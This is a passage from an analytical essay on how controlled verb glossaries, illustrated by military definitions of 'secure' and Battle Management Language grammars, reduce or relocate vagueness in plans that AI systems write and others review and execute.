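# Residual vagueness in controlled verb glossaries for AI plans

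## What a verb glossary is meant to fix

A verb glossary is a fixed or nearly fixed list of action verbs, each with one official definition that plan writers must use. Armies have kept such lists for decades so that an officer who reads "seize" or "clear" in an order knows what the sender meant. The same approach is appealing for plans that AI systems write and that people or other systems must then approve and carry out. It is harder to determine how much of an instruction's unclarity comes from the verb.

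An old joke from the US armed forces shows the kind of problem a glossary handles well. *humor Secure it* (Farber, 1996) gives a version then told in the Pentagon to explain why the services have trouble operating jointly. Told to "secure a building", Navy personnel turn off the lights and lock the doors. Army personnel occupy it so that no one can enter. Marines assault it, capture it and defend it with suppressive fire. The Air Force takes out a three-year lease with an option to buy. In *Humor* (2003), a page on the language site Wordorigins, the lease is for five years and the Marines destroy the building instead of holding it.

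The joke works because "secure" has several established senses in English, among them fasten, capture, protect and obtain, and each service picks a real one. Whoever gave the order knows which sense they meant and can say so. The compilers of a glossary settle this in advance for everybody by printing one sense and dropping the rest. US Army doctrine, for example, gives "secure" a single official definition. But an order can leave open how much force to use even when everyone agrees on what "secure" means. In the 1996 version, the soldiers and the Marines both end up inside the building keeping others out, but they differ over how much force to use on the way in.

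### Four defects that need different cures

People use "ambiguous" loosely, for almost any remark that leaves them unsure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) mentions the US policy of "strategic ambiguity" over Taiwan and films with ambiguous endings that don't settle whether the hero survives. Neither involves a word with two meanings. This loose usage causes problems for anyone drafting definitions, because the way to fix an unclear definition depends on what makes it unclear.

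A word or sentence is ambiguous in the strict sense if it has two or more distinct meanings and choosing one settles what it means. "Bat" is the stock example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives another, in which a driver asks "Do I turn left?" and the passenger answers "Right." The passenger meant either "correct" or "turn right" and can easily say which. Verbs can cause the same problem in law. In *Smith v. United States*, the question was whether a person who trades a gun for drugs "uses" a firearm in committing a crime, which a one-line definition in the statute could have answered.

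A vague word has one meaning but no sharp limit, so some present cases are borderline, and competent readers who know all the facts can still disagree on whether the word applies. For example, they can disagree on whether a man of 1.8 metres is tall, and measuring him again will not help. Narrowing the sense does not help much either, since "tall for an eighteenth-century Frenchman" has borderline cases of its own. Speakers can settle an ambiguity by saying which sense they meant, but they cannot settle vagueness this way. A parent can explain that by "child" they meant a young person and not simply somebody's offspring, but they cannot make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it, because the word does not already have that sharp sense and someone would have to stipulate it.

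Glossaries consist of stipulations, so they can address vagueness as well as ambiguity, but a stipulation replaces the original question with a different one. The encyclopedia's own verb example is whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him. If we stipulate that "decapitate" means "remove a head", the answer is yes, but people who still use the word in the old way have learned nothing about it. For a plan writer, the new meaning is harmless as long as every reader of the plan has adopted it too.

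The proviso about knowing all the facts also matters, because it excludes doubt that comes from missing information. A mother may be unable to tell by looking whether her son counts as obese, and may settle it by calculating his body mass index. She needed a measurement, and a better definition would not have removed her doubt. Reviewers of plans will have doubts like this all the time, and can resolve them by checking the facts.

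An instruction can also be underspecified, meaning that it leaves out a detail its meaning requires, such as how long to continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who announces a visit to "one of my sisters". The listener understands "sister" but doesn't know which city the speaker will visit. The setting often fills such a gap without anyone noticing. A customer who orders filet mignon from a waiter expects it cooked, but expects it raw when using the same words at the butcher's. A written plan may lose its setting when passed from one system to another. Some gaps are deliberate. A girl who asks for a toy rather than clothes narrows the range of gifts but wants to leave the choice to the giver.

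The remaining defect is open texture. A word can be clear in all familiar cases and still fail to settle an unforeseen one, so the defect goes unnoticed until such a case arises. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) takes the example of "mother" from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. For most of history, speakers could assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Then medicine made it possible for two different women to do these things. Asking which of them is the "real" mother gets nowhere, because the word developed when the question did not come up. One solution is to coin new terms, such as "gestational mother".

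Scholars disagree about whether vagueness is a kind of ambiguity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats lexical vagueness as a form of ambiguity because one vague expression stands for many possible contents. *Ambiguity and vagueness*, an overview chapter in a linguistics handbook, aims to stress how distinct the two are. The Stanford entry on ambiguity gives a good reason for separating them: both meanings of "bat" are definitely meanings of the word, whereas the possible cut-offs for "bald" are only acceptable ways of making it more precise. Glossary compilers can resolve an ambiguous verb by choosing among its existing senses, but for a vague verb they have to set a cut-off where there was none, and colleagues can fairly object to where they set it.

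### Gold, and vehicles in the park

The idea of open texture comes from Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher and member of the Vienna Circle, who called it *Porosität der Begriffe* (the porosity of concepts). William Kneale suggested the English name (Ogleznev 2022, *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*). In his 1945 paper *Verifiability*, Waismann argued against the view that a statement's meaning is the method of checking it. That view implies that one could in principle list everything that would prove a statement true, and Waismann thought no such list could ever be complete.

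Waismann's central example is gold. Suppose scientists define gold by its spectrum, the characteristic lines in the light it gives off, and someone then finds a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, but also emits a new sort of radiation. The definition, exact as it seems, does not settle whether the substance is gold. Waismann granted that such things do not happen but replied that they might, which was enough for his argument. People define gold only far enough to distinguish it from the other metals and alloys they need to tell it from, because their present purposes require no more. They leave the definition without limits in other directions.

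Shapiro and Roberts give a more formal definition, on which a predicate *P* has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of *P* nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether *P* holds of *a*. Established use includes any attempt to stipulate the meaning, so defining a verb in a glossary does not exempt it from open texture. Mathematical concepts are exempt. As Ogleznev explains, an inductive definition fixes "natural number" completely, and no empirical discovery could produce a doubtful case.

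Gold may be a poor example. Chemists now define it by atomic number, and the received view in philosophy is that terms for natural kinds have no open texture of this sort, because science will eventually find their limits. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics behind that view, but they find it intuitive that words for things people make, such as "car", "chair", "table" and "house", have open texture. Most plans deal with such things, so the exception for natural kinds would cover very few of the words in them.

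In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), Kit Fine calls a predicate extensionally vague if it has borderline cases and intensionally vague if it could have them. He says this is roughly Waismann's distinction between vagueness and open texture. If everyone had either a full head of hair or none at all, "bald" would have no borderline cases, but it could still have them. Similarly, a team that checks a new verb definition against every past order and finds no doubtful case has shown only that the definition is clear for those orders. A later order could still be a borderline case. Waismann also claimed that better rules can remedy vagueness but never open texture.

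Legal theory has its own version of this problem. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles, or aeroplanes. Hart argues that people could not communicate by means of rules unless general words had standard instances that no one doubts. A word therefore has a "core of settled meaning", surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases that share some features with the standard ones and lack others. Logic cannot settle these cases, because someone must decide whether a toy car counts as a vehicle before anyone can deduce whether the rule forbids it. Hart argues that a person has to take responsibility for this decision and its practical consequences.

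Ordinary speakers behave much as Hart's picture predicts. No one in the literature seems to have trouble classifying cars as vehicles, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites a 1978 study by McCloskey and Glucksberg in which people disagreed about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and some gave inconsistent answers.

Hart later borrowed the term "open texture" from Waismann in *The Concept of Law* (1961), and scholars have since argued about whether the two meant the same thing. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that Hart's notion is closer to what lawyers ordinarily call vagueness than to Waismann's claim about concepts. Zeifert (2020), in *Rethinking Hart*, treats the difference as one of degree, on a scale from cases that a drafter could have predicted to cases that no one could. The park rule gives Zeifert some support. Roller skates existed in 1958,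 and a careful drafter could have named them. Ogleznev's list of doubtful vehicles includes Segways and hoverboards, which no drafter could have named that year. They were a matter of open texture for the rule as Hart wrote it, but are ordinary borderline cases for a park authority today. It still makes sense to keep two words, because a glossary committee can be expected to deal with cases it could predict, like the roller skates, but not with cases no one could.

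People who try to turn rules into something a machine can apply still use Hart's division. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on formally verified law as a training signal for legal AI, matches what it calls bound determinations to Hart's core and open-textured analysis to the penumbra.

### Why AI plans would need defined verbs

An unclear verb in a plan may do no harm if the same person writes the plan and carries it out. It becomes a problem when one party plans and another acts, and several proposals for the safe use of AI separate these roles on purpose.

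The best known is from Eric Drexler, whose essay *The Open Agency Model* argues against picturing advanced AI as a single agent that forms its own goals, plans in private and then acts. Drexler would divide the work among separate roles. People supply a goal as a prompt, and several generative models propose different plans for reaching it. Other systems compare and criticise the plans and help select one. Task-oriented agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors watch the results and trigger revisions. The scheme is meant for large jobs, such as building a factory or developing a drug. It describes roles and relationships, so a very capable model could fill any of the roles. Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, quotes a newer Drexler essay with the same division of labour, in which competing models generate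 plans, humans with AI advisers choose among them, and specialised systems execute bounded tasks.

Much of the safety in this arrangement depends on the written plan. The reviewer does not need to understand how a model arrived at it. Drexler, writing on the Alignment Forum, accepts that the exchanges among models that develop a proposal may be uninterpretable. He relies on the plan calling for concrete actions by agents, which he says ensures "a basic form of interpretability". He is more guarded in a footnote, where he says that the components that execute a plan must be able to interpret it as actions and that humans may also be able to, "with caveats".

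An executor that can act on a plan has some interpretation of it, but not necessarily the same one as the reviewer. Suppose a planning model writes "secure the server room", a manager approves this with locked doors in mind, and the executing system cuts the room off from the network. Each performed its role, but the action the manager approved was never carried out. Approval is useful only to the extent that the reviewer and executor interpret the plan the same way. A verb glossary is meant to supply that shared interpretation once for all plans, instead of once per plan.

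Other recent work addresses the same concern. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) ask why capable models remain hard to deploy in open institutions. They propose "intent compilation": turning a partly specified human purpose into artifacts that people can inspect and that bind execution. They observe that in a closed world a checker largely comes with the task, as it does for a puzzle with a known answer, while in an open one no single source provides the verification. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls interpretive ambiguity a central obstacle to aligning AI systems with rules in natural language. It borrows two remedies from American law and reports initial promise for both. The first is to prompt a model with interpretive strategies modelled on the canons that guide judges, and the second is to rewrite the rules over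 several rounds until models apply them more consistently. A verb glossary resembles the second remedy, but its compilers fix a small stock of words beforehand instead of repairing each rule as it comes.

### Remove, reduce or relocate

What a fixed definition does to the unclear cases is in dispute, and there are three answers to choose from.

The most hopeful view is that a fixed set of verbs removes ambiguity and vagueness. The Stanford entry on vagueness notes that people have already eliminated both in miniature languages such as checkers notation and computer programming languages. A plan language is a restricted language with a fixed vocabulary and rules for building instructions. On this view, it could also be free of both once its verbs have proper definitions.

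A more modest answer is that defining verbs in advance reduces the number of unclear cases. Some would remain under any definition, but a reviewer and an executor who share a glossary would disagree less often about the instruction as a whole than a pair without one.

One sceptical view is that defining a verb only moves its vagueness into the instruction's object, boundary, conditions and success criterion (the test of whether the instruction has been carried out). If a glossary defines "secure" as keeping intruders out of a building, a reader may stop asking what "secure" means and start asking whether the loading dock is part of the building, whether a cleaner without a badge is an intruder, and when the job is over.

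The sceptic and the moderate can agree that a good entry leaves few doubts about the verb itself. They disagree about how many doubtful cases the whole instruction leaves, so those are the cases to count, with and without the glossary.

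## What the definition of "secure" settles and leaves open

Appendix B of the US Army's tactics manual, *FM 3-90* (2023), lists 27 "tactical mission tasks", which are defined verbs for what a unit must achieve. The definition of "secure" comes with several sentences of explanation, so readers can check case by case what it decides.

In ordinary English, Unit A could obey the invented order "Unit A secures Bridge 4 until relieved" by capturing the bridge, guarding it, closing it to traffic or bolting down its loose plates. The Army's entry should rule out all but one of these.

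In the core sentence of the entry, a unit that secures something "prevents the enemy from damaging or destroying a force, facility, or geographical location", so the verb means protecting something, not fastening it. The rest of the paragraph, numbered B-56, is commentary, which adds that the unit must also keep the enemy from overrunning or occupying the place and stop certain kinds of fire from hitting it. The unit need not occupy the ground immediately around the place if it can do both by other means. The commander must state how long the task lasts. The Army also defines a secured place in plain language as one that is "safe enough" to build and project combat power.

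The May 2023 edition of FM 3-90 appears to be the latest, though its wording may change. The U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'* (2026) describes how the Army is rapidly rewriting its doctrine around drones. It mentions a March 2025 update of FM 3-0, the Army's main operations manual, but no new FM 3-90. Richard Creed, who directs the Army's doctrine office, says in the article that new publications on technique prompt his staff to re-examine the broader field manuals.

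Some readers will not see the commentary, because the entry for "secure" in the U.S. Army's *Operational Terms* contains only the core sentence. The Army wants commanders and staffs, from company to corps, to use this dictionary when they instruct subordinate units. Suppose enemy infantry take Bridge 4 one night without damaging it and start driving supplies across. Unit A has failed under the full paragraph, because the enemy occupies the bridge, but it is hard to say that it has failed under the dictionary entry, because nobody has damaged or destroyed anything. A reviewer with the manual and an executor with the dictionary could therefore disagree about whether Unit A failed, although both would be using the Army's official definition.

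### Presence, attack and enemy fire

The Army settles much of the meaning of "secure" by contrasting it with three related verbs. A unit that *controls* an area maintains physical influence over it, either by being there or by dominating it with weapons. The enemy may still shoot at targets inside the area but cannot move ground forces through it. A unit that *occupies* an area moves in to control it without enemy opposition. A unit that *seizes* an area takes possession of it with overwhelming force against expected opposition.

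| Verb | Must the unit be on the spot? | Must it attack? | May enemy fire land there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | No, if it can keep off the enemy and enemy fire by other means | No | No direct fire and no observed indirect fire; the wording conflicts on unobserved fire |
| Control | No, if its weapons dominate the area | No | Yes |
| Occupy | Yes | No | Nothing specific, but fire would presumably count as opposition |
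| Seize | Yes, at least to clear the ground | Yes | No direct fire; nothing on indirect fire |

These contrasts decide cases that ordinary English leaves open. Unit A may secure Bridge 4 by covering it from a hill, without ever setting foot on it. A reviewer who expected sentries on the roadway cannot claim that Unit A disobeyed the order. In the Pentagon joke about securing a building, the soldiers who occupy it do more than their own doctrine requires, and the Marines who assault it would be seizing it in Army terms.

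The contrasts help only if staffs keep to them. MSTP's *Terminology and Graphics*, an older article by the staff of a Marine Corps training programme, criticises verbs that change on the way down the chain of command. In its example, a Marine expeditionary force's order uses "seize" for a task, and the order of the division below it changes this to "secure". The article notes that securing an area may need far less time and far fewer resources than seizing it, because a unit that seizes must also clear out the enemy. A division that plans only to secure the area could therefore arrive with too few troops to seize it.

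"Control" includes a requirement that "secure" lacks, even though "secure" looks stricter in the table because it also bans enemy fire. A unit that controls an area must stop enemy ground forces from moving through it. B-56 has no such clause; it requires Unit A to prevent overrunning and occupation. An enemy patrol that crosses Bridge 4 at two in the morning and keeps walking has arguably neither overrun nor occupied it. Unit A would then have failed to control the bridge but might still have secured it, which is probably not a result the Army wants.

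"Retain" causes similar trouble. A unit that retains terrain prevents the enemy from occupying or using it, and need not occupy it either. The Army does not explain how this differs from securing the same terrain, except to say that a retaining unit expects an attack and prepares for a decisive fight. The patrol's use of the bridge would count against a unit told to retain Bridge 4, so an officer who cares about enemy use should perhaps choose "retain".

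The Army also defines "occupy" and "control" in terms of each other. It explains occupying as moving into an area "to control it", and gives occupation as one way to control. Officers who have watched both on exercises will hardly notice, but the circularity matters more for a software system that has only the entries to work from.

### Shells that nobody is watching

The Army's dictionary defines direct fire as fire that uses the target itself as the point of aim. Rifles and tank guns usually work this way. Artillery mostly fires indirectly, at a place its crew cannot see. Fire is "observed" when an observer can see where the shells land and report back, so that the crew can correct its aim.

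B-56 first requires the unit to keep "enemy direct fires and observed indirect fires" from hitting the secured place. A few lines later, the Army drops the word "observed" when it contrasts "secure" with "control", writing that control allows direct and indirect fires to affect the location "while secure does not". It also omits the word in the paragraph on control, where it writes that securing does not allow enemy fires to land on the area at all. Finally, the Army excuses a unit from occupying the ground only if the unit can stop the enemy "firing at" the place, again without mentioning observers.

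Suppose an enemy battery well behind the front fires at the map coordinates of Bridge 4 with no observer. There is a good case that Unit A has not failed. The word "observed" looks deliberate, because the Army uses the same pair of phrases in its entry for "disengage", where a unit must move to a position that the enemy cannot reach with direct or observed indirect fire. The passages without the word could be shorthand. Also, a company at a bridge can chase off observers and keep tanks out of sight of it, but it usually cannot silence guns far behind the enemy's lines. If every unobserved shell counted as a failure, few small units could secure anything within artillery range.

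The core sentence is a problem for this reading. If an unobserved shell hits the bridge and breaks a span, the enemy has damaged the facility, which a securing unit must prevent. If the shell falls in the river, it does no damage, and only the unqualified passages suggest that Unit A failed to secure the bridge. The Army probably intends the narrow reading, but the text does not establish it, and a commander who relied on the broad reading could quote the manual in support.

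The Army wrote the rule several times and did not always use the same words. This inconsistency is not vagueness in the strict sense, and both "observed" and "indirect" may be clear enough in this case. The Army's editors could fix it by adding "observed" where it is missing or deleting it where it appears.

Drones raise a problem that is harder to fix by editing. According to the U.S. Army's statement, the March 2025 update of FM 3-0 tells units to protect themselves against constant observation. If small drones watch nearly everything near the front, then little artillery fire is truly unobserved, and the gap in B-56 shrinks by itself. But "observed" then acquires borderline cases of its own, such as shelling by a battery whose drone filmed the bridge an hour earlier and returned. A pilot who uses an explosive drone's camera to steer it into the bridge seems to use the target as the point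 of aim, which would make this direct fire. Yet the pilot may be behind a hill several kilometres away, where no rifleman or tank gunner could take a shot. Unit A might have blocked every line of sight to the bridge and still face fire that the definition arguably requires it to stop. This comes close to Waismann's open texture, because the new weapon has features of both direct and indirect fire.

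### Only the enemy

Unit A must protect the bridge from "the enemy", which the U.S. Army defines as a party identified as hostile against which the use of force is authorized. Looters who strip the bridge's copper cable, a lorry driver who hits the parapet, and a flood that washes out a pier are not normally enemies in this sense. Unit A could do nothing about any of them and still have secured Bridge 4 under the Army's definition.

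The definition settles these cases, but perhaps not as the person who approved the order would like. Someone who needs a convoy to cross the bridge on Friday will care as much about the flood as about the enemy. In everyday English, "secure the bridge" might well include protecting it from looters, but the glossary definition excludes them. A reviewer who knows the ordinary meaning and has not read the entry will approve a broader task than the one Unit A has to carry out.

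Reading "secure" as "provide security for" is an easy mistake, and it gives Unit A a broader duty than the verb's own definition does. The Army's dictionary gives the joint Defense Department definition of "security", which covers the measures a unit takes to protect itself against all acts that are designed to impair its effectiveness or that may do so. A careless driver's act may impair a unit's effectiveness, so protecting against it counts as security.

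"Enemy" also has doubtful cases within the scope of the definition. Armed men of unknown allegiance may drive up to the bridge before anybody has identified them as hostile. The dictionary has a separate word, "adversary", for a party that is only potentially hostile, and B-56 does not mention adversaries. It may also be unclear whether looters are working for the other side. Under the clause about authorization, a local militia may become an enemy if higher headquarters authorizes force against it on Tuesday. Unit A would then have to protect the bridge from people it could ignore on Monday, even though the wording of its order had not changed.

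### What Marines and allies mean by it

The *Marine Corps Supplement to the DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2018, amended September 2020) defines "secure" differently. To secure a position, terrain feature, piece of infrastructure or civil asset, a Marine unit must gain possession of it, with or without force, to prevent its destruction or loss by enemy action.

The Marine definition of "secure" includes "gain possession," but the Army's does not. An Army unit can secure a bridge it already holds, but it is unclear whether Marines can secure a bridge they took last week. The Army also allows a unit to secure another force, such as a column of engineers, whereas the Marine list contains only places and property.

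The older Marine definition, which MSTP quotes, covered only positions and terrain features, and added that the attacking force "may or may not have to physically occupy the area". The current entry omits this remark, which makes the hill above Bridge 4 a harder case for Marines than for soldiers. If a Marine unit commands every approach with its weapons but has nobody on the bridge, the entry no longer helps readers decide whether the unit possesses it.

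The revision also dropped the word "and". The older text required the unit to gain possession *and* to prevent destruction or loss, while the current text requires it to gain possession *to* prevent them. Read strictly, this changes prevention from half of the task to its purpose. Suppose a Marine unit captures Bridge 4 on Monday and loses it to a counterattack on Wednesday. Under the older wording, the unit has plainly failed. Under the current wording, its commander could argue that it carried out the task because it gained possession for the right purpose. The change may have been only editorial, and few officers would probably accept the argument, but readers should be able to rely on an official wording.

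The definition of "secure" in NATO's glossary, *AAP-06* (2019), was agreed in December 2018. It requires a force to gain possession of a specified area, location or objective and to prevent its use or destruction by a hostile entity. NATO thus keeps the "and" that the Marines gave up. The definition also covers use, which the core sentence of the Army's definition omits, so the enemy supply trucks on an undamaged Bridge 4 would clearly count as a failure. But it does not mention damage short of destruction. "Hostile entity" seems wider than the Army's "enemy", since it does not depend on anyone having authorized force. It might include an armed gang of looters, though not a flood.

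The services have no common definition of "secure", so a joint headquarters that orders its Army and Marine units to secure a bridge gives them two different tasks. The Army's dictionary puts one label on joint definitions and another on Army definitions that differ from the joint ones. The entry for "secure" has neither label, which under its conventions means that no joint definition existed when the dictionary was published. "Seize" does have a joint definition.

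Even within one service, "secure area" can have a different test from the verb "secure". For Marines, a "secure area" has received no hostile fire for 72 hours and is one where transport aircraft will most likely not come under fire. This test is far more precise than anything in the verb's definition. Marines who secure Bridge 4 at noon on Monday after a firefight will therefore not have a secure area there until noon on Thursday at the earliest. In NATO's glossary, a "secure area" is one in which its forces accept a specified degree of responsibility for persons or property, which is closer to a legal status. A language model that infers the meaning of "secure" from nearby text could easily apply one of these conditions where the other was meant.

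### From "seize" to "organized resistance"

A reader can also look up the words within a definition, and "seize" is one example. According to the U.S. Army, a unit clears the terrain within an objective after seizing it. The Marine Corps puts clearing first and defines "seize" as to clear, occupy and control a designated area. MSTP calls this "a task within a task".

An Army unit "clears" an area when it eliminates all enemy forces there by destroying them, capturing them or forcing them to withdraw, so that they cannot put up "organized resistance" and interfere with the unit's mission. A commander may limit the task to enemy forces above a stated size. The Marine Corps likewise requires its units to remove enemy forces and eliminate organized resistance.

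The chain of definitions ends at "organized resistance", which has no entry in the Army's dictionary. The nearest entry is "resistance movement", which concerns civilians who resist a government or an occupying power. Readers have to rely on the phrase's ordinary meaning, which leaves some cases open. Twenty soldiers under a lieutenant are organized and a lone straggler in a cellar is not, but two snipers who have lost touch with their company and agree by radio to take turns are somewhere in between.

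While the straggler is still in the cellar, the unit has not cleared the area if it must eliminate *all* enemy forces, but it has if it only needs to end organized resistance. The Army gives both tests in consecutive sentences and joins them with "so", as if passing one meant passing the other. Eliminating all enemy forces does end organized resistance, but an enemy soldier may remain after organized resistance has ended.

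Every dictionary has to leave some words undefined or define them in circles, as happens with "occupy" and "control", so the Army isn't at fault for leaving some undefined. But its writers can choose where to stop. "Organized resistance" is a poor place, because whether resistance is organized is a matter of degree, and a unit's claim to have cleared its objective may depend on it. "Direct fire" is a better one, because it depends on what the gunner aims at, which an outsider can usually check, except with drones.

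### Verbs outside the list

All of this applies only if the commander uses a verb from the list. According to paragraph B-2, commanders are not limited to the 27 tasks, and many of the words they use to state a mission have only their ordinary English meaning, although units must still share an understanding of what they are to do. A commander may therefore order Unit A to "protect" or "hold" Bridge 4, even though Appendix B has no entry for either verb.

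This makes the Army's glossary semi-closed at most. Commanders can order things that its writers did not foresee, but readers must work out which verbs carry an official sense. Some defined verbs are not on the list either. For instance, the dictionary defines "deny" as a task to hinder or prevent the enemy from using terrain, supplies or facilities. For Marine orders that depart from doctrine, MSTP suggests that the commander add an explanatory phrase ("By deny I mean...") or attach a glossary to the order.

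The list also changes. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-90-1* (2013) had 26 tasks, including "defeat". Ten years later, the Army had removed "defeat" and added "interdict" and "reduce". The Army's dictionary still defines "defeat", so an officer who trained on the older list could use the word in good faith without knowing that it is no longer a tactical mission task. An order or a software system that refers to "the Army's tactical mission tasks" needs to give the edition.

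The 2013 manual also sorted its tasks into actions by friendly forces and effects on the enemy, and it put "secure" among the friendly actions. The 2023 edition no longer sorts them, but it warns in B-2 that tasks involving only friendly actions rarely make a mission statement clear enough, and it recommends adding a purpose. If "secure" still belongs with the friendly actions, the Bridge 4 order, which gives no purpose, is probably not clear enough by the Army's standard.

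### Back to the bridge

Under B-56's definition of "secures", Unit A must guard the bridge, but it may do so from a distance and need not attack anyone. It must keep the enemy from occupying the bridge and protect it from tank fire and any shelling that an enemy observer directs.

Bridge 4 is a structure and so qualifies as a "facility", but the order does not specify whether it includes the approach roads. "Until relieved" meets the requirement to state a duration, since the Army accepts an event in place of a time. However, the joint definition of a relief in place covers the replacement of "all or part of a unit", so Unit A's duty is unclear when only its first platoon has handed over. "Unit A" is also ambiguous, because the Army lets a unit secure a place "by other means" without specifying whose means. Unit A might therefore rely on a neighbouring unit's guns without that unit knowing.

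A reviewer can see these expressions in the seven words of the order and query them, but "enemy" and "observed" appear only in the definition. The reviewer has to open the manual to discover that the order does not cover looters and may or may not cover a shell that nobody is watching.

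## How plan languages turn a verb into slots

The order "Unit A secures Bridge 4 until relieved" gives no purpose, and a reviewer has to notice the omission unaided. A program could also detect it if the order were a form with an empty box for the purpose. Plan languages turn orders into such forms. Their designers give each verb a verb frame, the set of entries that must accompany it, such as who acts, on what, where and until when. Each entry is a slot, which the plan writer fills with a name, a place, a time or a condition.

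Armies wanted plan languages largely so that they could send orders to simulators. In training, a staff writes orders for units that exist only in software. Galvin, in *Battle Management Language*, notes that getting those orders into the software still takes a good deal of work by people who are not there to be trained, because command systems and simulators often cannot exchange orders directly. Galvin uses "battle management language" for any code or vocabulary in which forces pass orders, from Roman flag signals to present-day doctrine manuals. In Galvin's view, the manuals often lack structure and clear rules and are "riddled with ambiguity and overlapping definitions", so they are unfit for the automation that many people want. The Army's conflicting statements about enemy fire on a secured place are a fair example. The capitalized term, Battle Management Language (BML), refers to a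 formal replacement that lets a program process orders and reports without a person to interpret them.

### From a word list to a grammar

Ulrich Schade and Michael Hieb proposed a grammar for BML in *Formalizing Battle Management Language* (2006). Allied armies already shared a data model, a common database design for command information, with a code for each type of task. Schade and Hieb complained that these codes were only words with a vague description. Sender and receiver could be sure that they had stored the same code for "secure", but its definition was written for human readers, so the receiving program could not use it to determine what to do.

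Objects were also a problem because verbs differ in which ones they require. "March" can be used without an object, but "block" requires someone to block, and "assist" requires another unit's task. If a database treats the object as an optional field for every verb, it will accept a block order that doesn't specify whom to block.

Linguists describe verbs by the companions they require, and Schade and Hieb built their grammar on that principle. Their general rule for an order, numbered (4a), is:

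*Verb Tasker Taskee (Affected | Action) Where Start-When (End-When) Why Label (Mod)\**

The vertical bar separates alternatives, the end time is optional, and the asterisk allows any number of modifiers. Each verb then gets its own version of the rule. For example, a rule for marching would need a route, and one for blocking would need a position and an enemy.

Schade and Hieb apply their grammar to an order for a Dutch brigade. The Bridge 4 order is short enough to explain slot by slot.

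| Slot | What goes in it | The Bridge 4 order |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | The task | Secure |
| Tasker | Who gives the order | Blank |
| Taskee | Who carries it out | Unit A |
| Affected or Action | Whom or what the task acts on, or another task | Bridge 4, perhaps |
| Where | A place or route | Bridge 4, perhaps |
| Start-When | When to begin | Blank |
| End-When (optional) | When to stop | Until relieved |
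| Why | The reason for the task | Blank |
| Label | A unique name, so that other orders can refer to this one | Blank |
| Mod (optional) | Any further detail | None |

Four required slots are blank, and a program can find them without knowing anything about bridges or enemies. The missing tasker and label hardly matter, because the heading of a real order would name the tasker and software can generate a label. The missing start time and purpose are real omissions.

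Bridge 4 is harder to place. If the bridge is what Unit A protects, it belongs under Affected. If a clerk enters it only under Where, the form wrongly implies that Unit A must be at the bridge. Tolk, Blais and colleagues (2009), in *Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages*, find the same difficulty in the traditional military scheme of five Ws (who, what, where, when and why). "Where" can be the location of the actor, the location of the action, or both, and they want the language to specify which. A writer can leave this open in English with "secures Bridge 4", but whoever translates the order into BML has to choose, and a careless choice could prevent Unit A from guarding the bridge from the hill.

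Frames work well against underspecification because a missing detail shows up as a blank. They do much less to reduce vagueness. "Near Bridge 4" fills a slot just as a grid reference does, unless the designers restrict the slot's values, in which case the writer has to turn "near" into a distance. Tolk and colleagues discuss a similar problem with reports. A scout may see about a dozen soldiers near a bridgehead and think they are probably hostile. BML needs an unambiguous format for this report, with standard ways to record likelihood and accuracy, but the scout is still unsure whether the soldiers are hostile.

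The 2006 grammar includes a Why slot but does not develop it. Hieb and Schade (2007) returned to the subject and observed that there was no well-established way to model a commander's intent. They wanted orders precise enough for automatic processing and expressive enough to carry the commander's goals, two aims that are in tension. It is far easier for a program to check that the Why slot is filled than to check that the task serves the stated purpose.

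### What an order means to a simulator

A complete form still needs an interpretation. For Schade and Hieb, a BML expression means the action that the simulator performs on receiving it. This definition works well inside the simulator. Suppose a programmer has decided that the enemy occupies a bridge once an enemy unit has stayed within 100 metres of it for ten minutes. Under that rule, the night patrol that walks across Bridge 4 has not occupied it, and two officers who disagree about the patrol can look at the code. The code covers every case that the simulator can represent, and other cases, such as looters in a program without civilians, never come up. The view that fixed verbs remove vagueness altogether is closest to true here.

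But the 100 metres came from the programmer. The Army's definition of "secure" gives no distance or duration, and another programmer could reasonably have chosen 300 metres and an hour. Tolk and colleagues point out that each simulator carries out an order through its own state machine, a fixed scheme that pairs situations with responses. The response can vary with the context, doctrine and rules of engagement that the simulator's builders had in mind. They conclude that BML "does not and cannot mandate" how a system implements a plan, and they advise analysts to judge an exercise by what the receiving simulators did rather than by the messages and the senders' intentions.

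This poses a difficulty for Schade and Hieb's account of meaning. If an order means what the simulator does, and two simulators do different things, the order has two meanings. "Secure" would again be ambiguous in the strict sense, despite its single official code, and an officer who reads only the message could not tell which meaning applied.

As a partial remedy, Tolk and colleagues propose a decision matrix, a table of which task to perform when a given event happens during a given activity. For example, a unit answering one call for artillery fire when a second arrives must first compare the priorities of the two calls. Planners could refer to such a table in an order, and engineers could compare it with the simulator's own scheme before an exercise. This would reveal some of the hidden choices, but it would also make the plan much longer, and the table could cover only events that somebody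 had thought of.

A real lieutenant at Bridge 4 has no code to consult and must decide whether the patrol matters, and a superior may later disagree. Tolk and colleagues accept this for units that can plan for themselves. Such a unit needs only the name of the task and works out the rest, a practice known by the German word *Auftragstaktik*. A robot or other machine without planning ability may need every action broken down into steps it can execute directly. Present-day AI agents can plan, so a bare verb is enough to start one, and it will supply the missing steps from its own interpretation of the verb.

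### C2SIM

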